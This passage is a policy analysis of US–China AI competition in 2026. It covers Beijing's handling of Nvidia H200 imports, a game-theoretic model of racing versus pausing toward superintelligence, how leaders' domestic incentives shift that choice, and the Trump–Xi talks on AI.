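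The January reports give the most detail about who did what. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* cites three people briefed on the customs order. Officials also told companies not to buy the chips "unless necessary", gave no reasons, and didn't say whether the ban was permanent. The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* then reported that the industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the AI start-up DeepSeek, while the planning commission was still working out the conditions. Huang said Nvidia had not heard of any such approvals.

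The approvals led to few deliveries. In May, Nvidia's finance chief said the H200 had not yet earned any revenue in China. By July, Beijing was preparing to let companies buy some, but the total might be under 200,000, less than half the January figure, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it needed and why. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The US had cleared up to 100,000 for each company, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland. Regulators offered Hong Kong as a location, though Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that Hong Kong can't supply enough power to run the chips.

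American records support the outline of this story. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that a US official told Congress in July that shipments had been "trivial". EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences for Nvidia and AMD chips, granted between December 2025 and May 2026 and marked "Approved, not shipped". The 20,000 chips delivered by August come to about 2 per cent of the 879,000 approved. American security reviews caused some of the delay, and outsiders can't tell from the records which body in Beijing held the chips back.

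### What AI developers wanted and what chipmakers gained

Chinese technology companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. A representative of one Chinese cloud company, quoted by Geopolitechs, said that Chinese chips only matched the much weaker H20. They were good enough for some work running finished models, but training new ones was harder. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

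Restrictions on Nvidia gave Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have won. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* says that smaller companies were switching to Chinese chips and that general uncertainty helped the chipmakers. Cambricon, a leading chipmaker, shipped 70,000 to 80,000 chips in 2025 and expected to ship about 150,000 in 2026. The state has also promised chipmakers subsidies, which Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* puts at up to $70 billion.

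The two industries don't divide neatly into opponents and supporters of imports. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, said imported chips could relieve the pressure on AI research. A consultant quoted by Geopolitechs thought Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million chips, so domestic makers would still have plenty of customers in the short term if H200s were imported. Alibaba wanted H200s and was also making its own AI chip.

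People who agree that China should lead in AI can still disagree about importing American chips because they have different time horizons, as in the American debate over selling them. A developer whose competitor will release a new model in the spring wants the chips, while a planning official with a ten-year target may refuse them. Wang and Delach cite a July 2025 interview in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that acknowledged the shortage of advanced computing power but warned that Nvidia's software locks customers in.

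### Provinces and cities that compete to build

Local governments have their own reasons to invest in AI. A mayor who attracts a well-known AI company can expect tax revenue and perhaps a promotion, while a successor or a state bank will bear some of the cost if the project fails.

Beijing often encourages local initiative. Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, draws on the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's account of how local officials develop their own policies while top leaders decide which ones spread. The special economic zones of the 1980s began this way, and Beijing later extended their methods to much of the country. Beijing can also end local experiments, as it did in 2021 when it ordered a crackdown on bitcoin mining, which several regions with cheap electricity had welcomed. Wu argues that local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and testing AI policy, and that companies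 exploit differences between jurisdictions.

Local competition can serve a national goal. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Competition can also produce waste. In July 2025 Xi complained that provinces kept launching the same kinds of project in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Reuters reported that month that many data centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, and that Beijing was planning a network to sell the surplus.

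China can have a glut of ordinary computing power and still be short of the best kind, because a data centre with older or mixed chips, far from its customers, may be useless for training a large model. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator who opposed buying the H200, nevertheless cited underused centres as proof that China had no shortage.

The earlier model of a contest between labs gives a rough idea of how much spending local rivalry could add. If ten cities compete for an AI industry worth 1, and each city's share depends on its spending, they spend 0.9 in total. A national government that cared only whether China had the industry could give it to one city and avoid most of this spending. A foreign analyst who added up the cities' budgets might conclude that Beijing had decided to race the United States, even though the cities were spending to compete with each other.

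China may also be cautious about importing chips and bold about building data centres because the two decisions follow different rules. Importing H200s seems to require several bodies to agree. If three bodies each have an independent 60 per cent chance of agreeing, all three will agree about 22 per cent of the time. A data centre may need only one local sponsor. If each of the mainland's 31 provincial-level governments has an independent 10 per cent chance of backing a doubtful project, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will.

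### Has Xi made China a single actor again?

Xi has concentrated power in the party and in himself. He ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has used party commissions to direct the ministries. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2021) notes that some scholars think his reforms have exposed the limits of the older model, and a few want to replace it. The essay tests the model on military-civil fusion, Xi's programme to bring the armed forces and civilian industry closer together. This is a sensible choice because Xi's control should be strongest over policies that matter to him.

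The chip decisions offer considerable support for the single-actor view. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell to zero after Beijing blocked the H20. Companies that had ordered two million H200s accepted a tiny fraction of them, and none publicly defied the government. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), thought Beijing was deliberately using uncertainty to create "a captive market" for Huawei while still letting companies buy the H20s they really needed. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) similarly called the July 2026 easing a "middle-ground solution" that gave Chinese chipmakers more time.

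On this view, Beijing imports just enough to cover what Chinese companies can't yet make. The January reversal then looks less strange, because customs may have held the chips until the ministries had written their rules. Officials had also left room for "necessary" purchases from the start. Beijing might also have been bargaining with Washington, which had formally cleared the exports that same week. Bendor and Hammond showed with their inspection game that a united government can look erratic.

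This explanation is weak because it fits almost any number of chips. An analyst could call 400,000 approved chips the amount China needed, and could say the same of 200,000 or 20,000. The supply of Chinese chips is unlikely to have changed enough between January and July to explain why the reported total halved. Bargaining among three bodies with different targets would explain the drop, but so would a leader changing his mind. One person close to the regulators, quoted by Fudzilla, said Lutnick's remarks gave "the coalition" another reason to promote Chinese chips. The word "coalition" usually implies that there are opponents, but one anonymous remark is weak evidence.

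The industry ministry, which had urged companies to avoid the H20, also supervises a university that bought H200s. In October 2026 the management school of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought two from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). It paid more than twice the price in the companies' reported orders. The university's cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each.

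These records are better evidence than an anonymous report, but they don't prove that anyone disobeyed Beijing. The university was on an American blacklist, not a Chinese one, and officials had discussed exemptions for universities in January. Two chips are also a very small purchase. Reuters' wider review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 found other universities and institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips. At the least, many public bodies remained free to use American chips despite Beijing's preference for Chinese ones.

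Xi's government is probably united on the goal of self-reliance and able to enforce a clear order to a few large companies. It seems less united on how many chips to import, which companies should get them and how soon. That is compatible with Lieberthal and Oksenberg's model, because they never denied that top leaders could override the bargaining. It would count against their model if ministries and provinces had stopped bargaining over matters that Xi hadn't settled himself.

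Internal records could show which view is right. If the planning commission and the industry ministry proposed different quotas and the final number fell between them, they were probably bargaining. If the leadership chose the number first and the ministries only wrote the rules, China acted much like a single actor. Outsiders can test Xi's control by looking at the data centres. If provinces kept starting duplicate AI projects after his complaint in July 2025, his control was limited even on a subject he had raised personally.

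### Why outsiders tend to see unity

An outsider can easily mistake silence for agreement, and an analyst who judges Beijing by Washington's standards will see far more unity than the evidence supports. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking that a government is equally likely to be united or divided over chips. In Washington, a divided government might have an 80 per cent chance of quarrelling in public, so seeing no quarrel raises the chance that the government is united from 50 to 83 per cent. In Beijing, where officials can ruin their careers by airing a dispute, the chance of a public quarrel might be only 10 per cent, so silence should raise the estimate only to 53 per cent.

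Official statements rarely clarify Chinese policy on American chips. When Reuters asked whether Beijing had told companies to avoid the H20, a foreign ministry spokesman said he wasn't aware of the situation.

Anonymous reports, by contrast, can overstate the divisions. Many probably come from people in or near companies that want Nvidia's chips, and these sources may find it safer to blame a ministry than Xi. Reporters also have more to write about when officials disagree.

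### Racing without a national decision

China's behaviour in 2026 fits neither of the two speeds in the RAND model, because private labs and local governments were pushing ahead while national regulators kept the best available chips away from the labs. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China was slowing its own labs by requiring approval to buy these chips. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would be unlikely to do this unless it expected Chinese chips to catch up before AGI arrived.

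A sudden advance may also come from a company the government has barely noticed. Graylin says Chinese AI is a fiercely competitive market and that neither Beijing nor Washington knew much about DeepSeek's work before the company became famous in January 2025. He has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies and thinks Washington exaggerates the race, so he may be inclined to stress competition among firms. But he accepts that the state can direct companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake. It has pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

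If the United States treated every Chinese advance as a national decision to race, it could speed up its own AI development in response to a decision Beijing had never made. Beijing might then decide to race in response.

The same division could make a Chinese promise harder to keep. Suppose Beijing agrees to hold back, and ten labs in different cities must all comply. If each lab independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is only about 60 per cent. This is below the two thirds needed for restraint in the earlier RAND example, so the United States should accelerate even if it is certain that Xi means what he says. For restraint to be the better choice, each lab's chance of complying would need to be just over 96 per cent.

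The calculation is probably too pessimistic for the most advanced models. Few companies can train them, and officials have been able to summon the main companies and instruct them directly. A lab in a distant city would also need thousands of advanced chips, and customs can stop foreign ones. A Chinese promise would be easier to enforce if it limited large clusters of these chips than if it relied on every city to turn away an ambitious company. But the more chips China makes for itself, the less customs can do, and Beijing would have to track what Huawei and its rivals sold to competing local governments.

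## A US and Chinese halt to superintelligence, decided by leaders who want to stay in office

Even if every Chinese lab obeyed Xi, both he and the American president would have to want a halt to superintelligence. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues argued that both countries could have selfish reasons to stop. Their argument concerns national interests, but a leader may expect to be out of office before the worst consequences arrive.

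### Two states that race or pause

In their model, each of two states either races, with ordinary precautions, or pauses to put safety first. The choice depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap Δ, which is the front-runner's lead over the laggard
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (the loser benefits as much as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost C of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states suffer whoever built it
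- the uncertainty σ, which measures how easily luck can outweigh a lead

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be larger than that. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a disaster was never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues give a pausing state a safety level of 1 and a racing state 0.85, so a racing winner causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. They base this figure on expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale.

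If a state's safety level is s and its rival's is r, its expected payoff is:

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

When both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if the states are equally capable. Racing against a pausing rival has the same effect as an extra lead of 0.15.

If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, each has an even chance of a safe win and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 68 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 0.76, and a state should then pause if its rival does.

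C must be higher for a state to pause while its rival races. Pausing then gives the state a 32 per cent chance of winning and a payoff of 0.321 − 0.102C. Racing gives a payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only once C reaches 2.16.

These two thresholds separate three of the model's four outcomes. Below 0.76, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 0.76 and 2.16, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable (Trust). Above 2.16, both states pause (Safe Harmony). The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires unequal states. If one state leads by 0.2 and C is 1, the front-runner pauses even though the laggard races, because the front-runner still wins 56 per cent of the time. The laggard would pause only if C were at least 1.57.

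The thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers. They fall to 0.23 and 1.22 if the loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7), and rise to 1.59 and 8.86 if luck matters less (σ = 0.1).

A pause in this model is also milder than a ban, because somebody still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, and it is always safe. A pausing state therefore gives up speed but keeps its chance of the prize. If a permanent ban were instead worth nothing to either state, and a state that broke it were sure to win, C would have to exceed 5.67 for the ban to hold. This calculation probably undervalues the status quo, but a lasting halt would still require more fear of disaster than the model implies.

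Roussel and colleagues concede that policy comes from "countless nested games among the actors within the nations". Their example is an American ruling party that wants to keep the presidency and so favours short-term decisions that may conflict with the country's long-term interest. They leave this for future work.

### A leader who may be gone when disaster comes

The model does not include leaders, so this illustration adds one. Suppose a disaster is equally likely in each of the next eight years, and a president with two years left cares about a disaster only if it happens before he leaves office. He counts a quarter of C but all of the prize, so both thresholds for pausing quadruple. He pauses if C is at least 3.04 when the rival pauses, or at least 8.66 when the rival races.

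If the true cost is 2.5, each country would do best to pause regardless of what the other did, but two leaders of this kind would both race regardless. The outcome moves directly from Safe Harmony to Preemption, although the danger is the same.

The discount makes more sense for disasters that ruin a government than for ones that end civilisation, which would kill a former president along with everyone else. The benefits of superintelligence might also arrive after the president has left office. If he also counted only a quarter of the prize, the thresholds would return to 0.76 and 2.16. A short term in office therefore encourages racing only if the credit comes earlier than the blame. That seems plausible, since investment, jobs and a rising stock market come before anyone knows whether the technology is safe.

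A leader's wish to stay in office can also favour a pause. Suppose voters fear AI and would punish him for racing, and the lost support matters to him a tenth as much as the prize. He still gives the disaster only a quarter of its full weight. The last row of the table shows what happens if voters punish him equally for pausing, because they think it makes the country look weak.

| Who decides | Cost at which it pauses beside a pausing rival | Cost at which it pauses beside a racing rival |
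|---|---|---|
| A state | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| A leader who counts a quarter of the cost | 3.04 | 8.66 |
| The same leader, if voters punish racing | Any cost | 0.35 |
| The same leader, if voters punish pausing | 6.96 | 16.97 |

A modest penalty from voters outweighs the effect of a leader's short term. To predict what a leader will do, a modeller should therefore find out whom the leader has to please and what those people would punish.

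### How many supporters a leader needs

A winning coalition is the group of people whose support a leader needs to stay in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built a theory around the size of this group in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Suppose a leader has 100 to spend. If he needs ten supporters, he can give them 10 each, but if he needs a thousand, he can give them only 0.1 each. If the same money could instead buy a public good worth 1 to everyone, the leader with a thousand supporters would buy it, while the leader with ten would pay bribes.

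Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, because a leader can't reserve it for his supporters. On this reasoning, democratic leaders should care about it more than autocratic ones. But the national security and medical advances that superintelligence could bring are public goods too, so democratic leaders also have more reason to want it.

The theory also gives democracies a reason to race harder. In a 1999 article, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argued that democratic leaders put more effort into wars than autocrats do, because they can't buy off a large coalition after a defeat. If Americans came to see AI as a war with China, their president might spend more on winning it than a dictator would.

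A longer expected time in office could also make the autocrat the more careful leader. If Xi, who has no term limit, expects to be in power for six of the next eight years, he counts three quarters of the cost, and his thresholds are 1.01 and 2.89. If the true cost is 3, he pauses even if the United States races, while an American president with two years left races even if China pauses. These numbers are guesses, but they are consistent with the theory.

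The main dispute over the evidence is whether coalition size has an effect separate from that of democracy in general. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the original tests had mishandled this distinction and that the main results did not hold after correction. Bueno de Mesquita's group accepted the criticism of its method and ran new tests, in which coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. None of the 31 was restraint in an arms race, so applying the theory to AI is still an extrapolation.

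### Leaders with nothing left to lose

George Downs and David Rocke described a more dangerous motive in a 1994 article on what they called gambling for resurrection. A leader who is losing a war and expects to lose office for it may keep fighting, because further defeat would leave him no worse off. Suppose continuing the war has a 20 per cent chance of a victory that gains the country 10 and an 80 per cent chance of a defeat that loses it another 10. The country should stop, since it can expect to lose 6 by continuing. But a leader who will lose office if he stops has a 20 per cent chance of keeping it if he continues.

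Voters can't easily solve this. If they punish every defeat, leaders gamble, and if they forgive defeats, leaders start too many wars.

A leader who is both behind in AI and in trouble at home should be the most tempted to keep racing while the rival pauses. This is the Subversion outcome, in which the laggard races while the front-runner pauses, and it would be more likely if the laggard's leader were insecure in office.

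The record of international crises gives this idea limited support. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2003 that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. This counts against the wider claim that insecure leaders seek out crises, though it doesn't directly contradict Downs and Rocke, who were mainly concerned with leaders already losing a conflict. In 2010 Alexandre Debs and Goemans found that the result of a war affected dictators' hold on office more than that of democratic leaders. They also found that dictators fared worse after losing power, and a ruler who expects prison or exile has more reason to gamble than one who expects a safe retirement.

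The theory is hard to apply to Trump. His party lost the 2026 midterm elections, but he can't run for a third term. He might want a spectacular American victory in AI or an equally spectacular agreement with China. Either would be a gamble with his reputation, and the theory doesn't predict which he would choose.

### Dictators who answer to their colleagues

Jessica Weeks showed that autocracies differ from each other as much as they differ from democracies. In a 2012 article, she classified them by whether the leader's inner circle could remove him and whether that circle was civilian or military. Civilians tend to be warier of war than officers, but their caution matters only if the leader has to listen to them. Using data on military disputes from 1946 to 1999, she found that civilian regimes with a powerful elite started no more conflicts than democracies, while regimes dominated by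 one man were more belligerent.

China after Mao fitted her cautious type fairly well, since senior party figures could constrain the leader. Xi has concentrated power and moved the country towards one-man rule. If party elders and senior officials can still punish him for a disaster, he has an audience that should dislike reckless racing. Otherwise, China's choice depends much more on his own opinion of the danger. Outsiders can't tell which case applies just from knowing that China is an autocracy.

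Officers and civilians may also view AI differently from how they view war. A civilian official who would never risk an invasion might see a faster AI programme as ordinary industrial policy and miss the danger.

### The cost of backing down in public

In James Fearon's 1994 theory of audience costs, a leader who publicly threatens a rival and then backs down loses support at home. Because the rival knows this, a public threat is more believable than a private one. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders lose more support by backing down, and can therefore signal their intentions more clearly.

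Audience costs could work for or against a halt on AI. A president who has publicly promised to pause is like the leader in the table whose voters punish racing, while one who has promised to beat China is like the leader whose voters punish pausing. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI. If audience costs are large, he has made it politically harder for himself to pause.

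Experiments suggest that leaders lose public support when they back down from a commitment. In a 2007 study, Michael Tomz told some Americans that a president had stayed out of a foreign conflict, and told others that the president had threatened to intervene and then done nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher in the second group. But in a later experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, a president who said that new information had changed his mind lost much less support. A frightening AI incident could give a leader a similar excuse for dropping a promise to win the AI race.

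The historical evidence for audience costs is weaker. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of, and that voters care more about the policy itself than about whether the leader is consistent. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that earlier studies had counted many incidents in which nobody made a real threat. In their own data, democracies' threats worked no better than those of other states. China should therefore be cautious about treating an American president's public promise as binding just because he answers to voters.

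### A deal that needs approval in both capitals

Leaders who did agree on a halt would still need support for it at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one level, while at the other each needs approval from domestic groups such as legislators, ministries or important industries. Putnam called the set of deals that would get this approval in a country its win-set. An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

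Suppose the United States offers China a yearly quota of advanced chips in return for inspections of China's largest data centres. China's leaders can win approval for inspections if they get at least 30,000 chips, and Congress will tolerate up to 60,000. If the two sides agree on the midpoint, China gets 45,000.

If Congress would tolerate only 40,000, the president can truthfully say that he has no more to offer. Splitting the difference then gives China 35,000, so his weakness at home gets him a better bargain. But if Congress would tolerate only 25,000, there is no deal, even though the president would gladly have conceded 45,000.

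*Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 collection of case studies that Putnam helped to edit, found that leaders seldom tried to shrink their own win-sets and seldom succeeded when they did. A smaller win-set could help a leader in bargaining, much as an owner gains by hiring an aggressive manager, but leaders generally prefer to keep their options open. A rival also has trouble telling a real constraint from an invented one.

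From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. Helen Milner argued in 1997 that divided government generally makes international cooperation harder, but a legislature is an obstacle only if it is less willing to cooperate than the leader. Congress might be more willing than Trump to limit AI and less willing to sell chips. It could then accept the limits on AI in a deal with China but reject the chip sales the United States had to offer in return.

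### American voters and the 2026 midterms

Polls suggest that American voters would tolerate a pause. Roussel and colleagues cite an October 2025 poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, conducted the poll. In surveys from 2023, about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Roussel and colleagues take such results, along with expert warnings and new government institutes, as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They also cite Biden's executive order, but Trump later revoked it, so rising public concern has not always determined policy.

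A leader also has to know whether people will base their votes on the issue. Someone can want superintelligence to be safe and still choose a candidate because of food prices, or want the United States to keep developing it if China does.

According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centres helped to shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that those backing the AI industry did badly, with most of the Republicans they supported losing.

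The industry had already become wary. The two main AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, as Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A consumer advocate told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres.

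Some of the evidence is ambiguous. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But these figures combine the two industries' money, so they don't show how AI groups did alone. Sponsoring a safety law also did not guarantee victory, even among Democrats, since Bores lost his primary in June (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

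Voters who object to a data centre may be worried about electricity bills or jobs, and a leader could satisfy them by building it somewhere else. The midterms therefore give politicians a reason to distance themselves from AI companies, but only a weak reason to support a halt. In the table's terms, the penalty for racing is probably above zero, but nobody knows whether it is close to a tenth of the prize.

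### Companies that campaign on a race with China

AI companies have tried to make pausing the riskier choice for American leaders. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they used fear of China to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and public support for data centres. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. When the administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times.

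The tactic predates ChatGPT. In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader who believes this story gives W a higher value. Raising W from 0.7 to 1 raises the lower threshold from 0.23 to 0.76 and the upper one from 1.22 to 2.16. If a leader thinks C is 0.5, this rules out a mutual pause. A company can get this result by persuading the government that second place is worthless, without having to argue that AI is safe.

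Transformer doubts that China is running the race that these companies describe. China's main AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, includes cautious language about exploring paths to general AI, and Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But several heads of Chinese labs say they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans once a rival gets close to building it.

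Some executives and officials sincerely believe in the race, and may have done so before anyone lobbied them. The companies also disagree about what to do. Anthropic used the threat from China to argue for tighter chip controls, which Nvidia opposed. OpenAI's president and investors funded the super PAC Leading the Future, while Amodei gave $1 million to its rival, Public First, which supports tighter regulation. Lobbying has made it harder for American politicians to appear relaxed about China, but it hasn't produced one agreed policy.

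The story can also weaken the people in China who want restraint. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI plan, which opened by describing a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. In Putnam's terms, a speech that pleases voters in one country can shrink the other's win-set.

### Trump and Xi's talks on AI in 2026

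Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the September meeting, Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving them out made an agreement easier to reach but removed the most obvious thing the United States could offer in exchange for real limits.

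Both governments confirmed in September that they would create a channel for reporting incidents and hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would count. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit brought no major breakthrough. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's statement still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). This small difference in wording lets each leader present the same agreement to his public in familiar terms.

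Neither leader moved towards a halt. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both had rebuffed recent calls from American technology companies to slow down. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the same report, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release.

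In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He said that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs still needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

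These agreements do little political harm to either leader at home, because an incident channel doesn't force any American company to delay a model or any Chinese ministry to give up a project. Leaders protecting their positions would choose measures like these first. But two unitary states that both thought C was below 0.76 would also race and set up a hotline, so it is impossible to tell from the talks whether the leaders are discounting the danger or don't believe in it.

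The incident channel might still affect the choice between racing and pausing. If each government learns of the other's near-disasters, both may raise their estimates of C, which could turn a race into a trust dilemma. But a leader who wants to stay in office has a reason not to report an embarrassing accident, and an unclear definition of an incident makes it easier to avoid reporting one.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem between them "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A friendship between two leaders may help them reach a deal, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor won't inherit the friendship. Trump also asked China at the meeting to do more for American farmers. A consultant told Ng that a farm deal was easier to reach than one on AI or chips, and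 that it could help Trump in agricultural states after the midterm losses.

The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026, with tariff cuts to finish and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. A deal that combined farm sales with limits on AI could widen the American win-set, because farm-state legislators would have a reason to vote for it. It would also give Trump something to show voters before he left office, whereas most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would come under later presidents.
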